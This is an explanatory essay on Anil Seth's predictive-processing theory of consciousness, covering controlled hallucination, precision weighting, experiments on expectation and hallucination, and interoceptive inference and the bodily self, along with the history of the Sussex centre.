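# Controlled hallucination and the beast machine: Anil Seth's theory of consciousness at Sussex

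## The Sussex centre and the idea of a predictive brain

Anil Seth is a British neuroscientist who directs the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science at the University of Sussex in England. He has proposed a theory of conscious experience with two connected parts. The first is that what people consciously see and hear is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, constrained by those signals. He calls this a "controlled hallucination". The second is that the experience of being someone depends on the brain's predictive regulation of the living body. For this part he borrows a phrase from René Descartes, who thought of nonhuman animals as "beast machines". Both parts draw on predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain perceives and acts by predicting its sensory signals and reducing the errors in those predictions. Other people developed most of that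 framework, and Seth applied it to consciousness.

### From the Sackler Centre to the Sussex Centre

Seth first came to Sussex in the mid-1990s for a master's degree. He recalls in *From COGS to Consciousness* that his psychology course at Cambridge had almost entirely ignored consciousness, and he wanted something else. He stayed for a doctorate on the evolution of complexity, then left in 2001 to work with Gerald Edelman at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. Edelman had won a Nobel Prize for work in immunology and was one of the few scientists then arguing for a biology of consciousness. Seth returned to Sussex as a lecturer in 2006.

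Sussex was able to set up a centre because its vice-chancellor at the time had connections with the Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation, which agreed to fund it. A student newspaper story, *Sussex fail to rule out further Sackler funding* (Wright, 2019), gave the reported size of the donation as £4 million. The Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science, co-directed by Seth and the psychiatrist Hugo Critchley, held its opening event on 21 April 2010, according to the University of Sussex's *A decade of consciousness science at Sussex* (2020).

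The name did not last. The Sackler family's wealth came mainly from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and critics had long accused the family of setting off the American opioid crisis. In February 2022 McBain, in *Is reality a hallucination?*, a profile of Seth for the New Statesman, reported that the foundation would give no new money and that a change of name was on the way. By July 2023 the change had happened: the University of Sussex (2023) announced twelve "Centres of Excellence", a status lasting five years, and the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science was among them. (Seth's own recollections use the newer name even for the 2010 opening.)

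Seth is now the sole director. The University of Sussex's *Our research* lists four deputies: Adam Barrett from informatics, Jenny Bosten from psychology, the philosopher Sarah Sawyer, and James Stone from the medical school. Critchley remains on the faculty.

That spread of departments reflects how the founders divided the work. The University of Sussex's *Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science* describes a basic-science strand, which combines theory, experiment and computational models of brain networks, and a clinical strand in psychiatry and brain injury. Each strand informs the other. For instance, patients in a "vegetative state" can be highly aroused yet show no apparent awareness, whereas arousal and awareness go together in healthy people. The controlled hallucination is Seth's own proposal, and the centre as a whole does not pursue one theory. Its members have also developed mathematical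 measures of how conscious a person is, and some study why people differ in suggestibility.

### The "real problem"

Seth takes his definition of consciousness from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that an organism is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that organism. It probably feels like something to be a bat, but probably not to be a stone. Any experience counts, including seeing a patch of grey, so the feeling need not be an emotion. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he takes to be a matter of what a system can do. He also holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on what people agree to say about it.

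Another philosopher, David Chalmers, set the terms of the modern debate in the mid-1990s by dividing the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) lists among the easy problems explaining how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli, integrates information and reports its own mental states. They are easy only in the sense that everyone knows what a solution would look like. The hard problem is why any of this physical activity comes with experience at all.

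Seth proposes to work instead on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of conscious experience through mechanisms in the brain and body. This includes explaining why an experience of red differs from an experience of anxiety, and what in the brain accounts for the difference. In a 2016 essay, which he introduced in NeuroBanter's *The real problem* (2016), he argued that researchers can make progress on this problem without first explaining why consciousness exists.

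This asks for more than the usual search for neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies an experience. In Rodriguez's interview, *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, Seth uses binocular rivalry as an example. An experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, and the viewer's experience flips between them while the stimulus stays the same. Brain activity that changes with each flip looks like a correlate of the experience. But the viewer also knows which image they are seeing and could report it, so the change might reflect that knowledge or ability instead. Experimenters have responded by not asking for a report, and critics answer that the viewer could still give one. Seth thinks this dispute can go on indefinitely, because a correlation is not an explanation.

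Seth's alternative is to start from some property of experience and look for a mechanism that would account for it. Every conscious scene is unified and differs from all the others a person might have had. Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi reasoned in the 1990s that the underlying brain activity should therefore be both integrated and highly varied. This would help explain why the cerebellum, at the back of the head, seems to contribute little to consciousness even though it holds about three-quarters of the brain's neurons. Its wiring is the wrong sort to produce that combination, an explanation Seth calls very convincing in Quanta Magazine's *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life’s Push Against Entropy*. He doesn't accept Tononi's further claim that integrated information *is* consciousness.

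The obvious objection, which Chalmers made to McBain, is that this does not answer the central question of how objective matter produces subjective experience. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* contains a blunter version, that the real problem is just one of the easy problems. That seems only half right, because the easy problems on Chalmers's list concern abilities, while Seth wants to explain what experiences are like. Still, a mechanism that explains what an experience is like may not explain why there is any experience at all.

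Seth's answer comes from the history of biology. Vitalists held that living things owe their life to an immaterial vital force. Boucher (2026), in *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?*, quotes a verdict that this was the usual belief among scientists until about the middle of the nineteenth century. Nobody found such a force, and as biologists explained metabolism, reproduction and homeostasis (the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady) one after another, the suspicion that something was missing faded. Seth, in *Who do you think you are?*, says that the hard problem of life "wasn't solved, it was dissolved", and he is optimistic that the same will happen with consciousness.

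He contrasts this with heat. Once people had built reliable thermometers, physicists could show that heat is a single measurable quantity, the average kinetic energy of molecules. If consciousness follows that pattern, it will turn out to be identical with some quantity, as Tononi proposes. Seth instead expects consciousness to turn out to be a cluster of properties, each with its own explanation.

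The analogy with vitalism shows that competent people have felt sure no mechanism could explain something, and have been wrong. As early as 1995, Chalmers replied that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, such as reproduction, so nothing was left to doubt once biologists had found mechanisms that perform them. He argued that we can explain every function associated with consciousness and still ask why experience accompanies them. Boucher suggests that vitalism can be read as an admission of ignorance, much like the view of some philosophers today that consciousness exceeds our understanding. This reading makes the two attitudes more alike but doesn't answer Chalmers's point about functions. The history of vitalism is therefore a reason for patience, and Seth himself says it remains to be seen whether experiments will solve or dissolve the hard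 problem.

The dispute has less effect on laboratory work than one might expect. Chalmers told McBain that Seth's way of mapping conscious states onto brain states is "pretty much the same approach I would recommend", though he and Seth disagree about what a finished map would achieve.

Drawing such a map requires a theory of what brains do, and there are many candidates. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites one review that found over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 15% of experiments ended up challenging any theory. Seth builds on predictive processing.

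### How a predictive brain works

A sheet of white paper still looks white when it is carried from a lamplit room into daylight, even though the light it reflects to the eye changes a great deal, from yellowish to bluish. That light is the product of the surface and the illumination, and the eye receives only the product. The surface and the light source are *hidden causes*, which the brain can't access directly and must infer from their effects. Since different combinations of the two can send the same light to the eye, the signal alone doesn't determine which combination produced it.

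According to predictive processing, the brain gets around this problem by working forwards, from causes to signals. It uses a *generative model* of how hidden causes produce sensory signals to predict the signal from a provisional guess, such as white paper under a yellow lamp. Higher levels of the sensory system send this prediction down to lower levels, which compare it with the incoming signal and send back the difference, called the *prediction error*. The higher level keeps its guess if the error is small. Otherwise it revises the guess and sends down a new prediction, repeating this until the error is as small as the brain can make it. This happens at many levels at once, with guesses about edges at lower levels and about objects at higher ones. Over longer periods, the brain also uses the errors to adjust the model itself, which is how it learns.

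Seth traces the idea to Immanuel Kant and then to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in the nineteenth century that perception is an unconscious inference of which we experience only the result. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built the idea into a computer model of the visual cortex, in which feedback connections carried predictions and forward connections carried errors. After training on natural images, some of the model's units responded to a short bar but responded less when the bar grew longer, as certain real neurons do. In the model, this happens because long contours are common in nature, so the higher level predicts them well and little error remains. Karl Friston extended the scheme into a general theory of the brain, covering action as well as perception, and later placed it under his free energy principle, a still broader claim about systems that persist. The philosophers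 Andy Clark, now also at Sussex, and Jakob Hohwy developed the idea of a predictive brain into an account of the mind.

So far nothing determines *how far* a guess should move when an error arrives. That depends on *precision*, the estimated reliability of a signal or a prior belief, which is the inverse of its variance. Suppose the brain is judging the distance of an object. Before looking, it expects the object at 20 cm, with a variance of 4. The senses put it at 26 cm, with a variance of 2. The precisions are then 1/4 = 0.25 for the prior and 1/2 = 0.5 for the senses. If both uncertainties are independent and bell-shaped, the best guess is the average of the two distances, weighted by precision:

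(0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 26) / (0.25 + 0.5) = 18 / 0.75 = 24 cm

The guess is closer to the sensory evidence than to the prior because the evidence is twice as precise. Precisions add, so the new precision is 0.75 and the new variance is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, which is lower than the variance of either source alone.

The same sum can be written as a correction to the prior. The prediction was 20 and the signal was 26, so the prediction error is 6. The weight on the error is the senses' share of the total precision, 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds:

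20 + (2/3) × 6 = 24 cm

This second form is the one that matters for the theory, because it needs only a prediction and a weighted error. The brain also doesn't have to do the division. It can start with a guess of 20 cm and let the errors adjust it. At 24 cm, the weighted sensory error raising the guess, 0.5 × (26 − 24) = 1, equals the weighted error from the prior lowering it, 0.25 × (24 − 20) = 1, so the guess stops changing.

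In dimmer light, the sensory estimate might still be 26 cm but with a variance of 16. Its precision would then drop to 0.0625, one-fifth of the total, so the same 6 cm error would move the guess by only 1.2 cm.

| Variance of the senses | Weight on the error | Best guess | Variance of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bright light) | 0.89 | 25.3 cm | 0.44 |
| 2 (the original case) | 0.67 | 24.0 cm | 1.33 |
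| 16 (near darkness) | 0.20 | 21.2 cm | 3.20 |
| 100 (almost no signal) | 0.04 | 20.2 cm | 3.85 |

In the last row, the brain perceives more or less what it expected. Accurate perception then depends heavily on whether the brain has estimated the precisions correctly. It will keep its expectations despite the evidence if it mistakes good signals for noise, and it will revise them in response to random fluctuations if it trusts noise.

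The brain can also remove an error by changing the signal, which is called *active inference*. Suppose the object is a cup 26 cm away, and the brain predicts it at 20 cm because the hand is about to bring it there. The arm moves the cup 6 cm closer, the sensory signal now matches the prediction, and the error disappears. Precision matters here too, because if the brain gave full weight to the evidence that the cup is still at 26 cm, it would revise the prediction and the arm would not move. Seth particularly stresses this side of the theory because a system that can predict something is well placed to control it, and he thinks brains evolved to predict chiefly in order to control the body.

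The arithmetic is ordinary statistics. Any good estimator would arrive at 24 cm, with or without predictions going down and errors coming up, so people whose judgements fit the formula give evidence that the brain weights information this way, but little evidence that it does so by exchanging predictions and errors. A brain could also, in principle, run the whole loop without being conscious. Seth also claims that the contents of experience correspond to the predictions, not to the signals that correct them. He told Rodriguez that this is "still really a hypothesis".

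## Perception as controlled hallucination

Seth's claim about experience goes further than predictive processing. In *Being You*, Seth (2021) sets out three ingredients, using the example of someone looking at a coffee cup. The first two, which come from predictive processing, are that the brain makes predictions and that prediction errors keep them tied to the actual cup. The third, which he calls the most important, is that the content of the predictions, not the sensory signals, determines what the person experiences. Other predictive theorists need not accept this third ingredient.

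"Prediction" here has to mean the updated guess. In the earlier distance example, the person would see the object at 24 cm, the brain's final guess, not at the 20 cm it first expected. The signals affect what the person sees only by changing the guess.

Seth first heard the phrase "controlled hallucination" from the British psychologist Chris Frith, and traced it to a seminar that Ramesh Jain gave in the 1990s, according to Closer To Truth's *Seth's Beast Machine Theory*. In *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, the philosopher Evan Thompson lists the AI scientist Max Clowes and the neurophysiologists Humberto Maturana and Rodolfo Llinás among those who held earlier versions of the idea.

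Andy Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, suggests reversing the phrase and calling hallucination a kind of uncontrolled perception. Perception is then the normal case, and hallucination is what happens when sensory signals no longer constrain the brain's guess. One of his favourite examples is an experiment in which people listened for the faint start of Bing Crosby singing "White Christmas". A substantial number heard it, although the recording contained only white noise.

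Under Seth's definition, a controlled hallucination still depends on the real world. A real cup must send the signals, and a guess that loses track of the cup will produce errors. Seth has encouraged the misreading that the world is unreal by remarking that "when we agree about our hallucinations, that's what we call reality", which, taken literally, would make reality a matter of agreement. The phrase also doesn't mean that people see whatever they expect, because errors move the guess towards the evidence, and expectation dominates only when the brain treats the signals as unreliable.

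### The argument and its two readings

The case for the claim has three premises:

1. Perception is inference, because sensory signals don't determine their own causes.
2. The result of this inference is a prediction, which the brain has adjusted until little error remains.
3. What a person consciously perceives is that result.

The first premise has the most support, though followers of the psychologist James Gibson reject it. They argue that a moving animal picks up enough structure in the light that it doesn't need inference. Predictive processing adds the second premise, since a brain could also reach a best guess by passing signals upwards through a series of filters. The third premise connects the first two to consciousness, and someone could accept those two while denying it.

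The conclusion can be read strongly, as saying that experience consists of the brain's best guesses, or weakly, as saying that scientists can usefully model experience as if it did. Seth generally writes in the strong form. Thompson has little quarrel with the weak form, since he grants that predictive processing offers a framework for testable models of the brain's role in perception, but he objects to identifying experience with the content of the brain's model. He argues that perceiving is something a whole animal does in relation to its surroundings, and that locating it inside the brain is like locating flight inside a bird's wings.

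A defender of Seth can point to dreams, in which people have rich experiences with very little sensory input. This suggests that brain activity can determine what an experience is like. Thompson could answer that dreaming of a cup isn't perceiving one. This dispute is about what perception is, and experiments are unlikely to resolve it.

Thompson also objects that the theory undermines itself, because if reality is a hallucination, then so is the theory. This objection succeeds against the slogan about agreement but not against the definition. A guess that evidence keeps correcting can be accurate, and scientific theories are guesses of that sort. Philosophy Now's *Perception as a Controlled Hallucination* criticizes the word "hallucination", which sounds radical only if one ignores "controlled". That criticism seems fair, and Clark's reversal avoids most of the problem.

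### The dress and the Müller-Lyer lines

In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because people could not agree on its colours. Some saw blue with black lace and others saw white with gold, even when looking at the same screen. The actual dress was blue and black.

As with the sheet of white paper, a viewer's brain has to separate the colour of the surface from that of the lighting. It can do this by dividing the light it receives by the lighting it assumes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patch of the photograph sends 1.5 times as much blue light as red. If the brain assumes bluish shade with the same ratio, the surface's ratio is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, and it looks white. If the brain assumes yellowish light with a ratio of 0.75, the surface's ratio is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, and it looks blue. In 2017 the psychologist Pascal Wallisch reported a survey of more than 13,000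 people that fits this account. Those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see white and gold, as were early risers, who presumably spend more of their waking hours in daylight.

The dress is good evidence for the first premise, because people viewed the same pixels with different assumptions about the lighting, and nobody chose what to see. It doesn't show whether the experience is a top-down prediction, because any theory on which the brain corrects for lighting would explain it equally well.

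The Müller-Lyer illusion looks like a problem for Seth's claim that perception is the brain's best guess. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads, even after we measure both. If perception is a best guess, it is unclear why the measurement doesn't correct it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took such cases to show that perception is largely unaffected by belief.

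The usual reply is that the relevant expectations belong to the visual system, not the person. Clark uses "belief" in this broad sense, and allows that people may disavow beliefs their brains hold. He cites honest placebos, which can relieve symptoms even in people who know the pill is inert. One old proposal about the Müller-Lyer illusion is that the fins resemble the corners of rooms and buildings, so the visual system treats one line as farther away and enlarges it. Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't give the visual system a detailed prediction about edges to compete with that interpretation.

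This may well be right, but knowledge does affect perception in other cases. Clark describes "sine-wave speech", in which engineers reduce a recorded sentence to a few whistles. Listeners hear only whistles until they hear the original recording, after which they can hear the sentence in the whistles. The theory needs a way to predict which knowledge will affect perception.

### Do expected images appear sooner?

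In *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness* (2015), Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues, including Seth, tested whether expectation affects how soon people consciously see an image. If an image becomes conscious when it confirms a prediction, people should see expected images sooner. If surprise brings an image to consciousness, they should see unexpected ones sooner. If expectation doesn't influence perception, there should be no difference.

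The team showed changing patterns to one eye, which kept a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness. Over 6.5 seconds the patterns faded while the picture, a face or a house, grew stronger. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any picture. Each trial began with a word. After the word "face", a face appeared 74% of the time, a house 10%, and no picture 16%.

| Experiment | People analysed | What changed | Result |
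|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Basic task | Expected pictures seen sooner than unexpected ones (p = 0.02) |
| 2 | 32 | Participants had to identify the picture | Same advantage (p = 0.002) |
| 3 | 38, 35 and 45, in separate groups | Predictive words, predictive shapes, or words that predicted nothing | Advantage with both predictive cues; none overall with unpredictive words |
| 4 | 38 | Some pictures appeared at full strength, with no competing patterns | Advantage only with the competing patterns |

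In the second experiment, faces and houses shared a key, so the cue could not have prepared a particular finger movement. The third suggests that the cue worked because it was reliable, since an arbitrary square also worked once it predicted a face. The fourth fits the idea that expectations matter most when signals are ambiguous. However, Pinto and colleagues point out that people may already respond to a clear picture about as fast as they can, which would hide any advantage.

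Liad Mudrik and colleagues found the opposite. In their work, a scene of someone putting a chessboard in an oven reached awareness sooner than one with a plate of cookies. Pinto and colleagues answer that chessboards and cookies also differ in simple visual features. Their own design is stronger on this point because it used the same faces and houses as both expected and unexpected pictures. *Dynamic Interactions between Top-Down Expectations and Conscious Awareness* reports support from a different method, the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that closely follows a first. Valid expectations made people more likely to see the second target.

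These results concern *when* or *whether* someone sees a face. They don't show that the experience of the face is made of predictions, because a theory in which expectation only helps the brain process the incoming signal would predict the same results.

### Imitating hallucinations

If hallucinations come from an imbalance between predictions and signals, changing that balance in an artificial system should imitate them. In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) built a system they called the Hallucination Machine. It used a neural network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Training normally adjusts the network to fit the images, but an algorithm called Deep Dream keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image, strengthening whatever features the network has detected. After many rounds,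 a human face might acquire the features of a dog. The team applied this algorithm to a panoramic film of the Sussex campus, which people watched in a headset that let them look around.

Twelve people watched the altered and the original film, then filled in a questionnaire that other researchers had used to study the psychedelic drug psilocybin. They rated the altered film as stranger and more vivid, with more patterns. Their ratings broadly resembled those of people given psilocybin in the earlier study, though the overall experience was less intense. On most other questions, the samples were too small to establish whether the answers were similar or different. *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* reports that altered-experience ratings rose again among 52 people who watched Deep Dream videos.

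In a further experiment, 22 people tried to hold down a button for one, two or four seconds while watching. The altered film did not affect their timing. Psychedelic drugs often distort the sense of time, so strange visual experience alone may not be enough to cause that distortion.

The machine is useful for separating a drug's visual effects from its other effects. It is a weak test of Seth's theory because it changes the film rather than the viewer's brain. Someone who sees a dog's face in the headset is correctly perceiving what the headset displays. Other methods also produce similar images. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics in terms of replay-dependent plasticity* describes hallucination-like images from a network whose training alternates between waking and dream-like phases.

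In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* (2024), Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman then asked why hallucinations with different causes look different. They added a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic images.

| Cause | Typical hallucinations | How the model imitated them |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia | Lifelike people and animals that appear unprompted | Generator on, with a target chosen regardless of the input |
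| Sight loss (Charles Bonnet syndrome) | Mostly lifelike and unprompted; often simple shapes too | The same, with the centre of the input blurred |
| Psychedelic drugs | Less lifelike, often growing out of the scene | Generator off, amplifying features already in the input |

The team interviewed 22 patients, 17 of whom could compare their hallucinations with the images. All 17 chose images made with the generator. In an online survey, 77 people who had recently taken psychedelics mostly chose images made without it. The team had planned for 200 respondents, so it called that analysis exploratory.

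These matches are less impressive than they sound. For complex hallucinations, the patients with Parkinson's disease or dementia chose images that had gone through an average of only three rounds of alteration and were still close to the original photographs. Most of these patients had already said that their hallucinations looked like ordinary sight, so their choices add little. The drug users rated their complex hallucinations at 3.16 on a scale from 1 (completely dependent on the scene) to 5 (completely independent), which gives little support to the assumption that such hallucinations develop from the scene.

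*Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026) has since proposed a third component, for judging whether an image came from outside or from within. This could help explain why some people take their hallucinations for real and others don't. If Suzuki is right, the sense that something is really there depends on more than a best guess about what it is. He proposes experiments to test this idea.

### Judging time without a clock

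Many psychologists have explained our sense of duration with an internal pacemaker. Roseboom, Fountas and colleagues (2019), in *Activity in perceptual classification networks as a basis for human subjective time*, tried to explain it without one. They showed 55 people silent videos of 1 to 64 seconds and asked how long each had lasted. They then fed the same videos to an image-recognition network and measured how much its activity changed from frame to frame. Each time the change passed a threshold, a counter went up by one. The threshold fell gradually until the next large change reset it.

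The team trained a further step to turn counts into seconds, using the videos' true durations and no human estimates. Across 4,251 trials, the model still made human-like mistakes. It overestimated short videos and underestimated long ones, and its answers were closer to people's when its input followed where they had looked. People judged busy city scenes about 6% longer than average and scenes in an office or café about 4% shorter. The model's errors followed the same order but were larger, and it overestimated city scenes by about 24%.

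So changes in what a person perceives could be enough to produce a sense of duration. The link to prediction is looser, because the network passes signals only upwards and sends no predictions down. Roseboom and colleagues suggest treating each frame's activity as a prediction of the next, so that the change between frames is the prediction error, but by that definition any system that compares successive frames would count as predictive. Brain scans give the general idea some support. Sherman and colleagues linked people's errors about duration to changes in visual cortex, and *Brain regions beyond the visual cortex are relevant to subjective time prediction* adds networks involved in attention and movement.

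### Objections from psychology

Much of the brain's predicting is unconscious, so something has to distinguish the predictions that people experience. Pinto and colleagues favour the view that a content becomes conscious when signals confirm it. Yet if the effect in their own experiment is perceptual, the prediction must already be helping the brain process the face while the face is still invisible. Matching a prediction to a signal is then not enough for consciousness. If the match must also pass some threshold, the theory would have to explain why crossing it matters. In 2020, Hohwy and Seth more modestly presented predictive processing as a theory *for* consciousness science and not yet a theory *of* consciousness. They thereby conceded that it addresses what people experience more than why they experience anything, which suits Seth's focus on the "real problem".

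Expectations might change what people report instead of what they perceive. This is a serious worry about the "White Christmas" result, since people who expect a song may be readier to report one, and suggestion can also shape such reports. Pinto and colleagues accept that a similar bias is possible in their study, because part of a picture can emerge before the rest and someone expecting a face might press the key on seeing a fragment. They found similar rates of false alarms after predictive and neutral cues, which counts against a large bias but doesn't exclude a small one. Sine-wave speech is harder to explain as a change in reporting. Clark reports that, with practice, listeners can understand new sine-wave sentences without having heard them in normal speech, and greater willingness to report words would not give them that ability.

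Attention is harder to rule out, because a cue that makes people expect a face also makes them look for one. Predictive theorists usually treat attention as an increase in the precision of some signals. This makes attention part of the theory, but it also makes explanations based on attention and expectation harder to separate.

A broader complaint is that a Bayesian model can fit almost anything. If researchers can choose both the prior and the precisions after seeing the data, they can explain a guess of 21 cm as easily as one of 25 cm. The remedy is to measure these quantities separately. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured how reliably people judged an object's height by sight alone and by touch alone. They used the results to predict people's judgements with both senses, and the predictions were close.

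The work on hallucinations has no such safeguard. In 2017 Suzuki and colleagues likened Deep Dream to imposing a strong prior on the senses. In 2024 Suzuki and colleagues used the same procedure for psychedelic hallucinations but interpreted it as a greater influence of incoming signals, in line with a newer proposal that psychedelics relax high-level predictions. If the same images can illustrate both accounts, they are not evidence for either. Clark himself says he lies awake wondering whether any theory could explain as much as this one seems to.

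### What neurons signal

Brain recordings bear mainly on the second premise. Neurons often respond less to a stimulus that is repeated or expected. Predictive theorists think this happens because the brain has cancelled prediction error. But the neurons may simply have adapted to the repetition, or expectation may sharpen the response, so that fewer neurons fire and those that do carry clearer information. Kok, Jehee and de Lange reported evidence of sharpening in human visual cortex in 2012.

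In the standard model, the brain subtracts its prediction from the signal, so error neurons should almost stop firing when a prediction succeeds. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) contrasts this with reports of sustained, precise responses to familiar stimuli, and describes the question as contested.

Some of the best evidence for error signals comes from mice running through a virtual corridor. When experimenters briefly freeze the scene while a mouse is still running, certain neurons in its visual cortex fire strongly. Adaptation to a repeated image doesn't easily explain this, because the neurons respond to the mismatch between the scene and the mouse's own movement. Attinger, Wang and Keller found in 2017 that these responses depend on the mouse having grown up with a normal link between its running and what it saw.

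Other recordings are less favourable to predictive processing. A 2021 paper cited in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) reports only limited evidence for sensory prediction errors in the visual cortex of macaques and humans. Westerberg and colleagues (2024) separated surprise from change by training animals on a sequence that normally ended with a different image, then sometimes repeating the old image instead, so that the last image was unexpected but not new. The repeated image had little effect in early visual areas, and responses to it appeared mainly in higher areas, whereas under the standard model errors should appear throughout the hierarchy.

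Even a clear answer here would not settle the third premise. Neurons could signal prediction errors in a brain whose experiences depended on something else, and the brain could reach its best guesses without subtracting anything. Deciding between theories of consciousness requires experiments for which they predict different results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large experiment of this kind, which tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory, the view that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Rival theorists had agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the results challenged both theories. The experiment did not test predictive processing.

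## The self as predictive regulation of the body

The second part of Seth's theory applies the same ideas to signals from inside the body. *Interoception* is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. The brain has no more direct access to these states than to objects outside the body, so Seth argues that it must infer them too. He calls this *interoceptive inference*, and he thinks it underlies emotions, moods and the feeling of being a living body. He first focused mainly on how the brain explains bodily signals, and later on how it controls them.

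### From presence to emotion

The first version dealt with presence, the sense of being here and now in a real world. Seth, Suzuki and Critchley proposed a model of it in 2012 in *An Interoceptive Predictive Coding Model of Conscious Presence*. *The Interaction between Interoceptive and Action States within a Framework of Predictive Coding* describes the model's two linked components. The agency component sends commands to the muscles, and the presence component sends them to the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the heart, gut and blood vessels. Each component predicts the feedback its commands should produce and compares that prediction with the feedback that arrives. According to *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, presence results when the brain suppresses errors in its predictions about the body.

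The relationship between presence and agency is open to dispute. The 2012 model places agency above presence in the hierarchy, whereas *Presence Is Reality* reports a rival model in which the purpose of presence is to generate agency.

Seth's 2013 paper *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* extended the idea to emotion. William James and Carl Lange had proposed in the nineteenth century that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body, so people feel afraid because they tremble. Because similar bodily changes accompany different emotions, appraisal theorists added a judgement about the situation, which makes a pounding heart feel like fear near a bear and like excitement before a race. Seth keeps both elements but doesn't separate them into a bodily stage and a thinking stage. In his account, the brain guesses the causes of its bodily signals at many levels at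 once, using what it sees and remembers as well as what it senses inside the body, and the emotion is the resulting guess.

The brain also influences the body. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, use blushing as an example. The brain predicts the bodily effects of embarrassment, and reflexes widen the blood vessels to make the prediction come true. Signals from the body then update the prediction, so neither the feeling nor the bodily change simply causes the other.

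There was little evidence for all this. Sel (2014), in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self*, found Seth's proposal worth investigating but noted that nobody had shown the brain processes the self in this way. Two years later, Seth and Friston wrote that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking. They did have an anatomical argument. The areas they place at the top of the interoceptive hierarchy, such as the anterior insula, lack a well-formed fourth layer, where errors from lower areas would normally arrive. Such areas may therefore be better suited to sending predictions than to receiving errors, which suggests where to look for interoceptive predictions but doesn't show that they exist.

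### A prediction the brain doesn't revise

By 2015 Seth was drawing on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control systems. One of its founders, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, used the term "essential variables" for quantities such as temperature, oxygen and blood sugar, which an organism must keep within narrow limits to stay alive. Seth came to see regulating these variables as the brain's main purpose.

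Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37.0 °C and its sensors report 36.4 °C. The brain keeps its prediction, and the 0.6 °C error triggers shivering and narrows the blood vessels in the skin. These responses bring the body back toward 37.0 °C, so the prediction acts as a set point, like the setting on a thermostat. If the brain instead revised its prediction to 36.4 °C, the prediction would be accurate and the error would disappear, but the body would go on cooling.

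Seth calls this *instrumental inference* because its purpose is to control a quantity, whereas the purpose of *epistemic inference* is to find out what is there. Epistemic inference can also involve action, such as turning a cup around to see its back. But Seth and Friston note that such experiments are riskier inside the body, because raising blood pressure too far to see whether it comes down again could be dangerous.

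Calling a set point a prediction is odd. When the body is at 36.4 °C, a prediction of 37.0 °C is false, and a brain that simply accepted it would have no reason to trigger shivering. The brain also needs a fairly accurate estimate of the current temperature to determine how strongly to respond. One solution is to put the two at different levels, with a lower-level estimate that follows the body's signals and a higher-level expectation that stays at 37.0 °C. The higher-level expectation then looks much like a goal. Seth proposes that the brain doesn't need separate machinery for goals, because a prediction that it does not revise will do the same job.

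Set points can also change before a need arises. *Allostasis* means keeping the body viable by changing its state in anticipation, as when blood pressure rises when someone stands up. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of someone who expects to meet an attacker. The brain temporarily changes its targets for the heart and hormones, so the body is ready to fight or run before any attack.

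Allostasis often involves ordinary behaviour. When blood sugar falls, reflexes can release glucose from the body's stores, or the person can make a meal. Seth and Friston suggest that the choice depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to prediction errors. If low-level errors get a lot of weight, the reflexes respond at once. Reducing that weight allows the person to cook first and correct the error by eating.

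### Why the self doesn't feel like an object

*Being a beast machine* (2018), by Seth and the Royal Holloway psychologist Manos Tsakiris, uses instrumental inference to explain why people don't experience bodily selfhood as an object and why it seems stable over time. *We Are Beast Machines* (2021), a Nautilus extract from Seth's book, illustrates the first feature with a coffee cup and a cricket ball.

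Someone looking at a cup has expectations about how it would look from other angles. These help the person find out what is there, and the cup appears as a solid object that exists independently of the viewer. A good fielder, by contrast, catches a ball without working out where it will land. The fielder keeps moving so that the angle of their gaze to the ball keeps rising, but more and more slowly, which ensures that they intercept it. Seth thinks the fielder experiences the ball's "catchability" more than its exact position.

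Seth thinks the experience of the body from within is more like the fielder's. To control blood pressure, the brain needs to know whether it is in range and what would bring it back, but doesn't need to represent it as a thing with a shape and a location. This would also explain why emotions feel good or bad. A prediction about an essential variable, unlike one about a cup in view, is always partly a prediction about how well the organism is doing. Fear of an approaching bear, for example, includes expectations about what running or standing still would do to the body.

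Seth holds that experience follows predictions, and instrumental predictions stay fixed while the body changes to match them. The body should therefore seem steady even though its signals fluctuate.

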